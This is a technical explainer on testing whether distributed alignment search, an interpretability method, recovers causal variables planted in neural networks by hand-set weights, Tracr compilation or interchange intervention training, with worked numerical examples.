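# Testing whether distributed alignment search recovers planted causal variables

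## What distributed alignment search looks for and how it is scored

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a neural network carries out. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called activations, computed from the previous layer. Anyone with access to the network can read the activations, but they come without labels. A researcher may suspect that a network solves its task by first computing some intermediate fact and then using it. DAS tests whether some part of the activations plays the role of that fact. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple algorithm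 is a faithful simplification of a more complicated system.

Checking the results of DAS is harder than running it, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore also run the method on networks they have built or trained to contain a particular intermediate variable (for example, through interchange intervention training), where they can detect mistakes.

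### An algorithm with two intermediate variables

Much of the work on DAS uses the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects a, b, c and d, and the correct output is the truth value of (a==b)==(c==d). The output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one pair matches. For example, AABB and ABCD are True, while ABCC and BBCD are False. The letters show only which objects match within one input.

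The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. It can be written as a high-level causal model, which is a small graph of named variables, each depending on its parents. This model has four input variables, two intermediate variables (left equality and right equality) and an output. Other algorithms give the same answers. For example, one could carry the identity of the first object forward unchanged and do all the comparing in the last step. Because these algorithms give the same output on every input, testing their outputs can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires intervening on the intermediate steps.

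The interference DAS relies on is the interchange intervention. It takes two inputs, a base and a source. The algorithm runs on the base, except that one variable takes the value it would have had on the source. With BBCD as the base, ABCC as the source and left equality as the variable to swap, the steps are these:

| Run | Left equality | Right equality | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base BBCD | True | False | False |
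| Source ABCC | False | True | False |
| Base, with left equality from the source | False | False | True |

This pair is a demanding test because the output turns True only if exactly one of the two truth values is copied from the source. Both inputs give False when left alone, so copying nothing or copying everything also gives False.

If the base and source inputs agree on left equality, the algorithm predicts that the swap will not change the output, so an intervention with no effect would match the prediction. When their left-equality values are independent and each is True half the time, they agree in half of randomly drawn pairs. The floor for a score on this task is therefore about 50%.

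### The same swap inside a network

An interchange intervention on a network replaces part of the activations from the base run with the values that part takes on the source input, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the replaced part plays the role of left equality, the network's output should match the algorithm's prediction.

The operation is easy to follow in a network with hand-set weights, such as the one Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* sets up for the equality task. Each object is a pair of numbers, and the first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of them hold the positive parts of a − b and b − a, so all four are zero exactly when a equals b. The other four do the same for c and d. For a base of the form BBCD whose last two objects are (−0.45, −0.55) and (0.78, −0.83), the first four neurons are at 0 and the last four are at 0, 0.28, 1.23 and 0. For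 a source of the form ABCC whose first two objects are (0.28, −0.95) and (−0.45, −0.55), the first four neurons are at 0.73, 0, 0 and 0.40.

The swap copies those four values into the base run. The later layers add up each block of four, which gives 1.13 and 1.51, and then subtract 0.999999 times the total of the two sums from their absolute difference. The result is about −2.26. The network outputs False if the result is above zero and True otherwise, so the altered run gives True, as the algorithm predicts. Without the swap, the first sum is 0, the result is slightly above zero, and the output is False. The hand-set network matches the algorithm on all 2,048 interchange examples, which also include swaps of right equality and of both variables at once.

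Networks that learn their weights from examples rarely reserve particular neurons for particular variables, because nothing in training encourages them to. A variable may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may help represent several variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that inspecting the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm.

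A two-neuron network from the original DAS paper shows how this affects the test. The network computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. It is correct on all four input pairs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's p with the source's makes p and q both true in the algorithm, so the algorithm predicts True. In the network, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and the first hidden value is 0.60 on the source. Copying that value into the base's first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs False and the test fails.

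The hidden layer still encodes p. Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate exactly p and its second exactly q. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again, the hidden values add up to 1.88 and the output is True. The earlier attempt failed because it divided the layer into individual neurons, but the variables lie along other directions.

### The search for a rotation

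In a real network the angle is unknown and the layer has many more than two dimensions, so DAS learns the rotation. Let u be the activation vector on the base input and v the vector at the same place on the source input. DAS multiplies both by an orthogonal matrix R, replaces k coordinates of the rotated base vector by those of the rotated source vector, rotates back, and lets the network run on from there. The new activation is

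h′ = Rᵀ [ (I − M) R u + M R v ]

where I is the identity matrix and M is a diagonal matrix with ones at the k chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Because R is orthogonal, its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. Writing P for the product RᵀMR turns the same formula into

h′ = u + P (v − u)

and P is the projection onto the k chosen directions. The swap thus moves the base activation towards the source activation along those k directions and leaves it alone along all others. Only the span of the k directions matters for the result, which is why an efficient implementation need not store the whole of R. For two directions in a layer of 512 neurons, 512 × 2 numbers will do in place of 512 × 512. With two high-level variables, each has its own block of coordinates, and each block can come from a different source input. The blocks are at right angles to each other, so that a swap in one leaves the coordinates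 of the other untouched.

For each base and source, a program performs the interchange intervention on the high-level causal model and records the output. This output is the counterfactual label, the answer the network should give if the hypothesis is right. The loss is the cross-entropy between this label and the network's output after the swap. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the altered run assigns to the label, summed over the pairs. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, while the network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. Gradient descent does not adjust the intervention size k or the site, meaning the layer and position where the swap takes place.

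The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If IIA is 100% over all possible pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under that alignment. A lower IIA measures how well the algorithm approximates the network. Ordinary task accuracy is the special case in which base and source are the same input. Because the search uses the labels of its training pairs, a fair score requires different pairs. For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 pairs for training the rotation and 19,200 for testing it, but their main table reports accuracies on the training pairs.

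Their results on a network that solves the task perfectly show how much the rotation helps. A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached an IIA of at most 0.60 for the algorithm with both equality variables. In the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 0.88 with an intervention size of 1, 0.97 with a size of 2 and 1.00 with a size of 8. In the third layer it stayed at 0.50 for all three sizes, presumably because the network has already combined the two truth values into the answer by then. A researcher who tested only the third layer would therefore have concluded that the variables were absent.

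Geiger and colleagues use an orthogonal matrix so that the search only rotates the activations, without rescaling them. They note that any invertible and differentiable map would fit the definition, including a non-linear one, and that a rotation would score imperfectly on a variable that lies along a curved surface in activation space. They thought non-linear maps would be hard to compute and, given the linear connections inside networks, unlikely to be necessary.

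### Learning the intervention size

Choosing k by trial is practical in a layer of 16 neurons, but in a layer of 1,024 it would take up to 1,024 separate searches for every site, and trying only a few sizes risks missing real structure. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this step in *Interpretability at Scale* with a variant called Boundless DAS, which they applied to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

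Boundless DAS gives each variable a stretch of the rotated coordinates and learns where the stretch begins and ends. A hard boundary has no useful gradient, so the method starts with a blurred one. Coordinate i receives a weight between 0 and 1,

mᵢ = σ((i − s)/β) · σ((e − i)/β)

where s and e are the learnable start and end, σ is the sigmoid function (which rises smoothly from 0 to 1) and β is a temperature that sets the amount of blur. During training the new value of each coordinate is a blend, mᵢ parts source and 1 − mᵢ parts base. With s = 0, e = 3 and β = 1, coordinate 2 has a weight of 0.64 and coordinate 5 still has 0.12. At β = 0.1 the two weights are practically 1 and 0. Training lowers β step by step, so that the blends come closer and closer to true swaps, and for the final evaluation every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1. The score at the end is therefore an ordinary IIA, with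 the intervention size as one of the results. The rotation is still the bulk of what the search has to learn: for a single token position in Alpaca it is a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers.

### Score, location and subspace

"DAS found the variable" can mean three things, from least to most strict. Score recovery means the search reaches a high IIA. Location recovery means the high score appears at the layer and position where the variable is. Subspace recovery means the k directions the search finds are the ones that carry the variable. In the 20-degree network, for instance, the direction for p is (0.94, 0.34), and a search recovers the subspace if it finds that direction or one very close to it.

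A high score does not guarantee that the search has found the right directions. *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) describes a network with three hidden neurons that only copies its input x to its output. The hidden values are x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. In normal operation only the third neuron matters, since the output layer ignores the first and the second is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the correct counterfactual output. The same swap is correct for every other pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% along a direction that plays no part in how the network normally computes its output. Swapping the third neuron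 also scores 100%, so IIA cannot distinguish this direction from the neuron the network normally uses.

If we don't know how a network works, we can test score recovery but not location or subspace recovery. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is computed from the algorithm's predictions and the network's outputs, which are available for any network. To test location or subspace recovery, we must already know where the variable is and along which directions it lies. We know this if we set the weights by hand. If we plant the variable through training, how much we know depends on the training method.

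The score can be wrong in two opposite ways. The first is that DAS may miss a variable that is there. This can happen because the researcher picked the wrong site or too small a subspace, the variable doesn't lie in a flat subspace, or gradient descent stopped at a poor rotation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a search may find no alignment because the search itself failed. To reduce the risk of a poor rotation, both DAS papers run each search from three random starting points and keep the best result.

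The other error is to report a variable that is not there. Keeping the best of several runs does not prevent this and may make it more likely. Because the search adjusts millions of numbers to produce the desired outputs, it may find directions that push the network to the predicted answer even though the network never computes the variable. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues measured the score of a random rotation, which was about 0.50 for two of their candidate algorithms and about 0.60 for the other two. The scores differ because the share of pairs whose answer the swap should flip differs between algorithms. They also ran the search at a token that comes before the information the variable depends on, where nothing should align.

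DAS can fail to find a planted variable (a miss) or give a high score in a network known to lack the variable (a false report). Testing for both errors requires both kinds of network, because a procedure that gave every network a high score would pass every test that used only planted variables.

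## How a known variable is planted in a network

Researchers plant a known variable in a network by setting the weights by hand, compiling a program into weights, or training the network until swapping chosen activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. They know most about where the variable is when they set the weights by hand, but the resulting networks are quite unlike the ones people want to interpret. Training produces more natural networks, but leaves researchers less sure where the variable is.

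### Weights set by hand

In the hand-set equality network of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues assign each equality variable a block of four neurons in the first hidden layer and leave the later hidden layers unassigned. With three possible objects, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one variable requires a base and one source, which gives 6,561 pairs. Swapping both requires a base and two sources, which gives 531,441 combinations. A computer can run all of them, so IIA can be computed exactly instead of estimated from a sample.

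More than one subspace is correct even in this network. In the version worked through above, the later layers use only the sum of the four left-equality neurons. Copying all four values from the source run sets that sum to its source value. Swapping only the component along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) does the same, and it leaves the differences between the four neurons unchanged. The two swaps produce the same output for every pair of inputs, so a search that returns this one direction is as correct as one that returns all four dimensions.

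### Programs compiled into weights

Writing weights by hand is impractical for anything much larger. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated the work for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps one activation vector, called the residual stream, for each position in a sequence of tokens. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) compute on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it.

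The input to Tracr is a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. One example program computes, for each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". It first sets a variable is_x to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere, and then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one. The compiler works in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph with one node per operation.
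2. It lists the values each node can take.
3. It translates each node separately. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.
4. It places these parts in layers, so that every value exists before a later part needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables.
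6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The network for the "x" program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and the running share of x tokens. On the sequence x, a, c, x, the first MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the is_x dimension. The second attention layer then writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into the running-share dimension. We therefore know that is_x appears only after the first MLP and which single direction it lies along.

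Training would rarely produce such weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero. Each variable also keeps its own axis through all layers, whereas trained networks probably reuse dimensions. A method could do well on compiled models just by exploiting this structure. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the basis to hide it, and regard a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

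They also tried to make compiled models more realistic by using a learned matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The original model had stored each token's target position as a choice among several dimensions, while the compressed one stored it as a single number, so the compiler's record of where everything was stored was no longer exact.

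### Interchange intervention training

Interchange intervention training (IIT) plants a variable by gradient descent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced it before DAS, and the two methods use the same kind of loss. But where DAS leaves the network's weights alone, IIT changes them and keeps the location fixed. For one variable V, the loss is

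L(θ) = Σ Loss( C[V ← V(s)](b), N[H ← H(s)](b) )

where the sum runs over pairs of a base input b and a source input s. C is the algorithm, N is the network with weights θ, and H is the group of neurons that the researcher has assigned to V. The two terms are the outputs of the algorithm and the network after the same interchange intervention. A loss of zero over all pairs guarantees an IIA of 100%.

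The paper's smallest example is a network for "p and q" with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs. Now assign p to h₁ and q to h₂. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable, and 6 of the 32 swaps give the wrong output, so IIA is 81.25%. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap p. In the algorithm, p becomes 1 and q stays 1, so the label is True.
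2. Run the network on both inputs. The source run gives h₁ = 0.45, and the base run gives h₁ = 0.05 and h₂ = 0.5.
3. Copy 0.45 into h₁ of the base run. The output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means False. The logistic function turns −0.05 into a probability of 0.4875 for True, so the loss is −ln 0.4875 ≈ 0.72.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent. The error is 1 − 0.4875 = 0.5125, and the published results correspond to a step size of 0.1, so the bias rises by 0.0512. Each output weight rises by 0.0512 times the value of its hidden neuron. The weight from p to h₁ rises because p was 1 in the source run, and the weight from q to h₂ rises because q was 1 in the base run. The weights from q to h₁ and from p to h₂ stay at 0.05, because q was 0 in the source run and p was 0 in the base run.

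| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from p and q to h₁ | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.5012, 0.05 |
| Weights from p and q to h₂ | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.5512 |
| Output weights | 1, 1 | 1.0231, 1.0256 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.9488 |

The same swap now gives about 0.13, which means True, and all 32 swaps are correct. The loss on this pair is still about 0.63 because the network gives the correct answer with low confidence. IIA can therefore be 100% even when the loss is above zero.

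In step 4, IIT differs from ordinary training. The altered run depends on two inputs, so the gradient flows back through both the source run and the base run. In a deeper network, the weights below the swap receive an update from each run.

Geiger and colleagues then planted variables in three larger networks:

| Task | Planted variables | Assigned activations |
|---|---|---|
| Read four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer | The four digits | The four quadrants of an early layer in an image network |
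| Turn a written command into moves on a grid | Size, colour and shape of the target | Three blocks of 25 numbers in the encoding of the noun |
| (same task) | Vertical and horizontal distance to the target | Two blocks of 50 numbers in the state from which the network starts to produce moves |
| Decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another | The logical relation between the two verb phrases | The vector at the first sentence's verb, in one layer of the language model BERT |

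On digit combinations missing from the training data, IIT reached an IIA of 94.85%, compared with 20.60% for ordinary training. In BERT, both IIA and task accuracy came close to 100% when the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later, and were lower for earlier layers. The researchers also trained BERT on extra sentence pairs made by swapping phrases in the text. This gave excellent task accuracy but very low IIA, so a network can learn to answer correctly without storing the variable in the chosen place.

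Planting can also fail. On the grid task, IIT alone reached an IIA of only 5.24% on test commands that required moving in a direction that never occurred in training. Success also depends on the choice of activations. In the image network, assigning the digits to layers near the output did not work. A researcher needs to check on fresh pairs that the planting has succeeded before using such a network to test DAS.

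*pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on networks, made IIT easier to use by supporting it directly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT in models for patients with type 1 diabetes, and again notes that different assignments of variables to activations can give different results. A stricter form of the training is the most relevant successor for testing interpretability methods.

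### Strict IIT and InterpBench

IIT swaps only the activations assigned to a variable. It doesn't directly constrain the other components, which may still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the planted circuit (the components that are supposed to do the computation). Suppose the nodes compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and the output is their sum. The last two cancel, so the network is always right. Swapping the first node also gives the right result for every pair of inputs, so the IIT loss is zero. But with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping only the second node gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 instead of 5.

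Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a penalty for such effects:

L_strict(θ) = Σ Loss( y(b), N[U ← U(s)](b) )

Here U is a component outside the circuit and y(b) is the correct output for the base input. Swapping U should not change the output, so the label is y(b). For each pair of inputs, training makes one update for a swap inside the circuit, one for a swap outside it, and one for the task without a swap.

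InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained in this way. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a Tracr model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the Tracr programs, and the other 59 come from the existing TracrBench collection. The tasks include reversing a sequence, removing repeated tokens, detecting spam keywords and checking whether numbers are prime. For each program, Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer with up to four attention heads per layer, while the Tracr model usually has one or two. They assign each head of the Tracr model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new transformer's remaining heads are outside the circuit.

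The 86th model performs indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". The planted algorithm is a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2. One part detects which name occurs twice, another passes that information on, and a third raises the score of every name except the repeated one. The network has six layers, and each part of the algorithm is assigned a whole layer.

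Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main Tracr-based models until two scores reached 100% on validation data: interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Models added later fall slightly short. For example, the one that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.92%, and 99.62% of swaps outside its circuit leave the output unchanged.

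To check that the networks use the planted circuit, the researchers swapped one component at a time and counted how often the output became wrong. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any component of the circuit changed the output in almost every case. Swapping components outside the circuit almost never changed it, and did so in at most 9% of cases. In the indirect object model, components in the circuit changed the output in 48% to 100% of cases, and those outside it in at most 0.1%. In networks trained with plain IIT on the same tasks, components outside the circuit often had large effects, so the strict penalty is needed for the planted circuit to serve as the right answer.

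In harsher checks, replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average activation still had little effect, but replacing all of them at once left the 14 main models that choose among categories with accuracies between 63% and 100%. The model for the "x" program, whose answers count as correct if they are within 0.05 of the original, dropped to 0%. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a share between 0 and 1, only 84% of its answers passed. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing many components at once can push a network into states it never normally enters. But the training had swapped only one outside component at a time, so it could not rule out joint effects, such as one component taking over when another fails. For the 69 later models, they swapped a random half of the outside components together.

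The SIIT model's weights look far more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than the compiled Tracr model's do. On the "x" task, Gupta and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, between each model's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained transformer. It was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model.

### What stays open after planting

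A successful planting guarantees that the chosen activations play the role of the variable on the tested interventions. The result may not hold for other inputs. In one version of the digit experiment, Geiger and colleagues left out swaps between different quadrants. IIA was 99.47% on the training data and 16.88% on new digit combinations. Swaps also create internal states that no input produces. In the "p and q" example, the swap gave hidden values of 0.45 and 0.5, a pair that none of the four inputs produces. The network's behavior in such states is known only for the swaps that have been tested.

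The variable may also be present in places where nobody planted it. Plain IIT doesn't check for copies. Strict IIT discourages other components from using a copy, but a later layer of the circuit may still carry the variable onwards. DAS is therefore not necessarily wrong if it finds the variable somewhere other than where it was planted.

Planting also doesn't single out one subspace. After the training step above, h₁ still depends slightly on q. With the updated weights, copying along any direction within 14 degrees of h₁ also gives the right answer for all 16 pairs. InterpBench constrains the subspace even less, because it plants variables in whole heads, MLPs or layers without constraining the directions inside them. It can therefore test whether a method finds the right component, but not whether DAS finds the right subspace. Gupta and colleagues leave planting variables in subspaces,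 which would allow that test, to future work.

A further problem is that IIT usually plants a variable in chosen neurons, and DAS exists to find variables that don't line up with neurons. If the variable occupies the first k neurons and the search starts with no rotation, the score is perfect before the first step. A fair test has to hide the basis. The simplest way is to multiply the activations h at the site by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q and multiply the next layer's weights W by its transpose:

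W Qᵀ (Q h) = W h

The network computes exactly what it did before, but the planted variable now lies along k columns of Q instead of k neurons. We know Q but do not give it to DAS, so we can test DAS by comparing the subspace it returns with the planted one.

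## Does the search find the planted variable?

Almost nobody has directly tested whether DAS finds a planted variable. A literature search found no published run of DAS on a network trained with IIT or strict IIT, on an InterpBench model or on a compiled Tracr model, even though the models are public. Such a run may still exist. The available evidence is indirect and comes from a two-neuron network with a known answer, networks that learned a task without a planted variable, one study of tasks with known hidden variables, and tests of other methods on planted circuits.

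Gupta and colleagues write that networks with known circuits are also a good way to test methods that discover features, the variables a network represents. They left such methods out because each of their models performs only one task, and so has too few features to show superposition (the packing of many features into few dimensions). This is a good reason to leave out sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate features in superposition, but it matters less for DAS, which looks for one named variable at a time. Geiger's tutorial includes an equality network with weights set by hand, a trained one and an introduction to DAS, which are the parts needed for a small direct test.

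### A rotation chosen by hand

In the 20-degree "p and q" network from the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues undid the rotation by hand and got an IIA of 100%. This proves that the right rotation exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

If we swap the first neuron in this network in place of p, 15 of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs give the output the algorithm predicts. The only failure is the pair worked through earlier. Swapping the second neuron in place of q also fails on one pair. A direction 20 degrees away from the right one can therefore have an IIA of 94%.

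For p, IIA reaches 100% only within about 6 degrees of the right direction on the side of the first neuron, and within about 3 degrees on the other side. The range is narrow because the network has almost no margin. When p and q are both true, the hidden values add up to 1.88 and the threshold is 1.8, so a swap that is slightly off can push the sum too low. The small network that received one step of IIT had more margin and tolerated an error of 14 degrees. A perfect score therefore narrows down the direction more in some networks than in others.

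### Networks that learned the equality task

The best-known results for DAS come from networks that Geiger and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality in the ordinary way, without planting a variable. The networks have three hidden layers and solve the task perfectly. Geiger and colleagues searched each layer for three candidates: both equality variables, left equality alone, and the identity of the first object. Intervention sizes are per variable, and each score is the best of three runs on the training pairs.

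| Neurons per layer | Intervention size | Both equalities, layer 1 | Both equalities, layer 2 | Left equality, layer 1 | Left equality, layer 2 | First object, layer 1 | First object, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
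| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

In the third layer, every score lies between 0.49 and 0.53. The scores for the equality variables thus fall from layer to layer, but this does not count as recovering their location, because there is no independent evidence of where the variables are.

The learned rotation matters, because the first-layer score for both equalities fell to 0.73 when Geiger and colleagues replaced it with the closest alignment to individual neurons. To check what the left-equality subspace contains, they froze the rotation and ran a second search inside the subspace, using half its dimensions, for the identity of the first object. This search scored 0.50 or 0.51, so the subspace seems to carry the relation between the objects rather than the objects themselves.

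This second search can also show that a result is misleading. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". Searching inside that subspace for the identity of a single word gave an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the subspace encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

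In the equality table, gradient descent also seems to have missed a better solution that was available. With 16 neurons and an intervention size of 8, the search for both variables reached 1.00 in the first layer. Some of its training pairs swap only left equality, so the eight directions it assigned to left equality must work almost every time. The search for left equality alone could have chosen the same eight directions, but the best of its three runs reached only 0.90. This comparison assumes that both searches used the same trained network, as the description of the experiment suggests.

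Scores on training pairs can be too high, but this probably matters little here, because there were 640,000 pairs and the rotation of a 16-neuron layer has only 256 entries. It matters a great deal when pairs are scarce. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which uses DAS to study how a transformer compares numbers, reports that a search with 16 training examples reached an IIA of 1.000 on those examples and 0.688 on new ones. The study used 128 examples instead.

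### Tasks with known hidden variables

In some tasks, researchers know the hidden variables because they used them to generate the data. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, ran DAS on networks trained on one such task, Alchemy. Each input contains examples of potions changing the size, shape or colour of stones, followed by a new stone and potion. The network has to predict the resulting stone. Three hidden variables determine the rules: a graph of possible changes (109 options), a mapping for the potions (48) and a mapping for the stones (32). Together they give 167,424 sets of rules.

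The researchers compared two transformers. The ordinary one processes the examples and the new question together. The other first compresses the examples into a fixed-size vector, the bottleneck, and only then receives the question. All the information it uses from the examples has to pass through this vector, so the researchers know where to search.

For each hidden variable, DAS learned a projection onto 10 dimensions. Changing a hidden variable sometimes leaves the answer as it was, so the researchers rescaled the score on new pairs to

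(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy without any swap. If the baseline were 0.6, for example, an IIA of 0.9 would become 0.75. In the bottleneck, swaps produced the correct counterfactual answers. In the ordinary transformer, the researchers couldn't find a subspace that did.

The failure has two possible explanations. The ordinary transformer may hold the hidden variables in a form that the search missed, perhaps spread over many layers and positions. Or it may never compute them, and may instead answer by comparing the question directly with the examples. Planting the variables would settle which explanation is right, but these networks had no planted variables and could solve the task in any way that worked.

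The success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the base and the source in each pair differ in only one of the three hidden variables. Copying the entire bottleneck from the source would give the right answer too, as long as the network normally answers correctly. The result shows that 10 dimensions are enough to carry the change, but not that copying them would leave the other two variables unchanged if those also differed. To test that, the base and the source would have to differ in all three.

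### Other methods on planted circuits

Researchers have used planted circuits mostly to test location recovery, which is whether a method finds the right components. Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery methods on InterpBench. These methods look for the parts of a network that do a task, not for directions inside those parts. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and checks the effect, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). It had been hard to tell which of the two was better on networks where the correct circuit was unknown.

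*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) later compared three methods on 16 InterpBench models by counting the connections each got wrong. Between 72% and 81% of the errors were connections the method missed, and the rest were connections it wrongly added.

Compiled models are an easier test. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect separation between attention components inside and outside the circuit in four Tracr models. But the paper defines the components outside the circuit as those that write only zeros to the residual stream.

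New planted networks can be hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used strict IIT to train transformers for 30 further programs, but discarded 21 because the transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one more because the program took too long to compile. If DAS scored badly on one of the 21, the network could be at fault rather than DAS.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to testing subspaces. It compiles programs that detect the letter a followed by b, so the directions for the intermediate variables are known. It then scores pairs of directions by how well a linear approximation predicts the network's response when those directions are removed. It compares the true pair with every wrong pair of named directions and with 500 random pairs. For the variable that records whether the current token is b, the true pair had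 a lower error than every random pair. The best random pair had an error of about 0.006, and the paper treats only differences below one millionth as ties. The experiment tests a scoring rule and doesn't search for the directions. But DAS needs the same comparison, since a score can only identify the right subspace if wrong ones score worse.

### A perfect score at the wrong angle

IIA often does not reflect that distinction. Suppose the activation at a site has two coordinates, (v, n). The planted variable v is −1 or 1, n is some other quantity, and the output is the sign of the first coordinate. The base has v = −1 and the source has v = 1, with the same n. Swapping v should turn the output from negative to positive.

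Now swap along a direction w = (cos θ, sin θ), which is at an angle θ to the planted one:

1. The source minus the base is (2, 0).
2. The component of this difference along w is 2 cos θ.
3. The swap adds that component to the base, so the new activation is (−1 + 2cos²θ, n + 2 sin θ cos θ).

After a swap from v = −1 to v = 1, the first coordinate equals cos 2θ, which is positive for every angle below 45 degrees. A swap from v = 1 to v = −1 gives −cos 2θ, and if both inputs have the same v, nothing changes. Every direction within 45 degrees of the planted one therefore has an IIA of 100%. At 30 degrees, the first coordinate is 0.5 instead of 1 and n is wrong by 0.87, but the output is still correct every time. Beyond 45 degrees, every swap that should flip the output fails, so IIA is 50% if half the pairs agree on v.

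DAS trains on the loss, though, and the loss differs between these directions. If the probability of a positive output is the logistic function of five times the first coordinate, the loss on this swap is 0.007 at 0 degrees and 0.079 at 30 degrees. With enough training, gradient descent would turn w towards the planted direction. But a researcher who stops when IIA reaches 100% can't tell from the score how far w has turned.

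When n differs between the two runs, part of that difference leaks into the first coordinate:

−1 + 2cos²θ + (n_source − n_base) sin θ cos θ

Suppose n is either a or −a, with equal probability and independently of v. In the worst case, n changes by 2a in the direction that works against the swap, and the output is correct only if tan 2θ is below 1/a. The more n varies, the fewer directions have a perfect score:

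| Values of n | Angles with an IIA of 100% | IIA at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both runs | Below 45° | 100% |
| ±1 | Below 22.5° | 87.5% |
| ±3 | Below 9.2° | 75% |
| ±10 | Below 2.9° | 75% |

A test of subspace recovery therefore needs pairs in which other quantities vary widely. The pairs in the Alchemy experiment are like those in the first row, since the other two hidden variables were the same in both runs. An output that depended on n as well would also help, because the swap at 30 degrees wrongly changes n.

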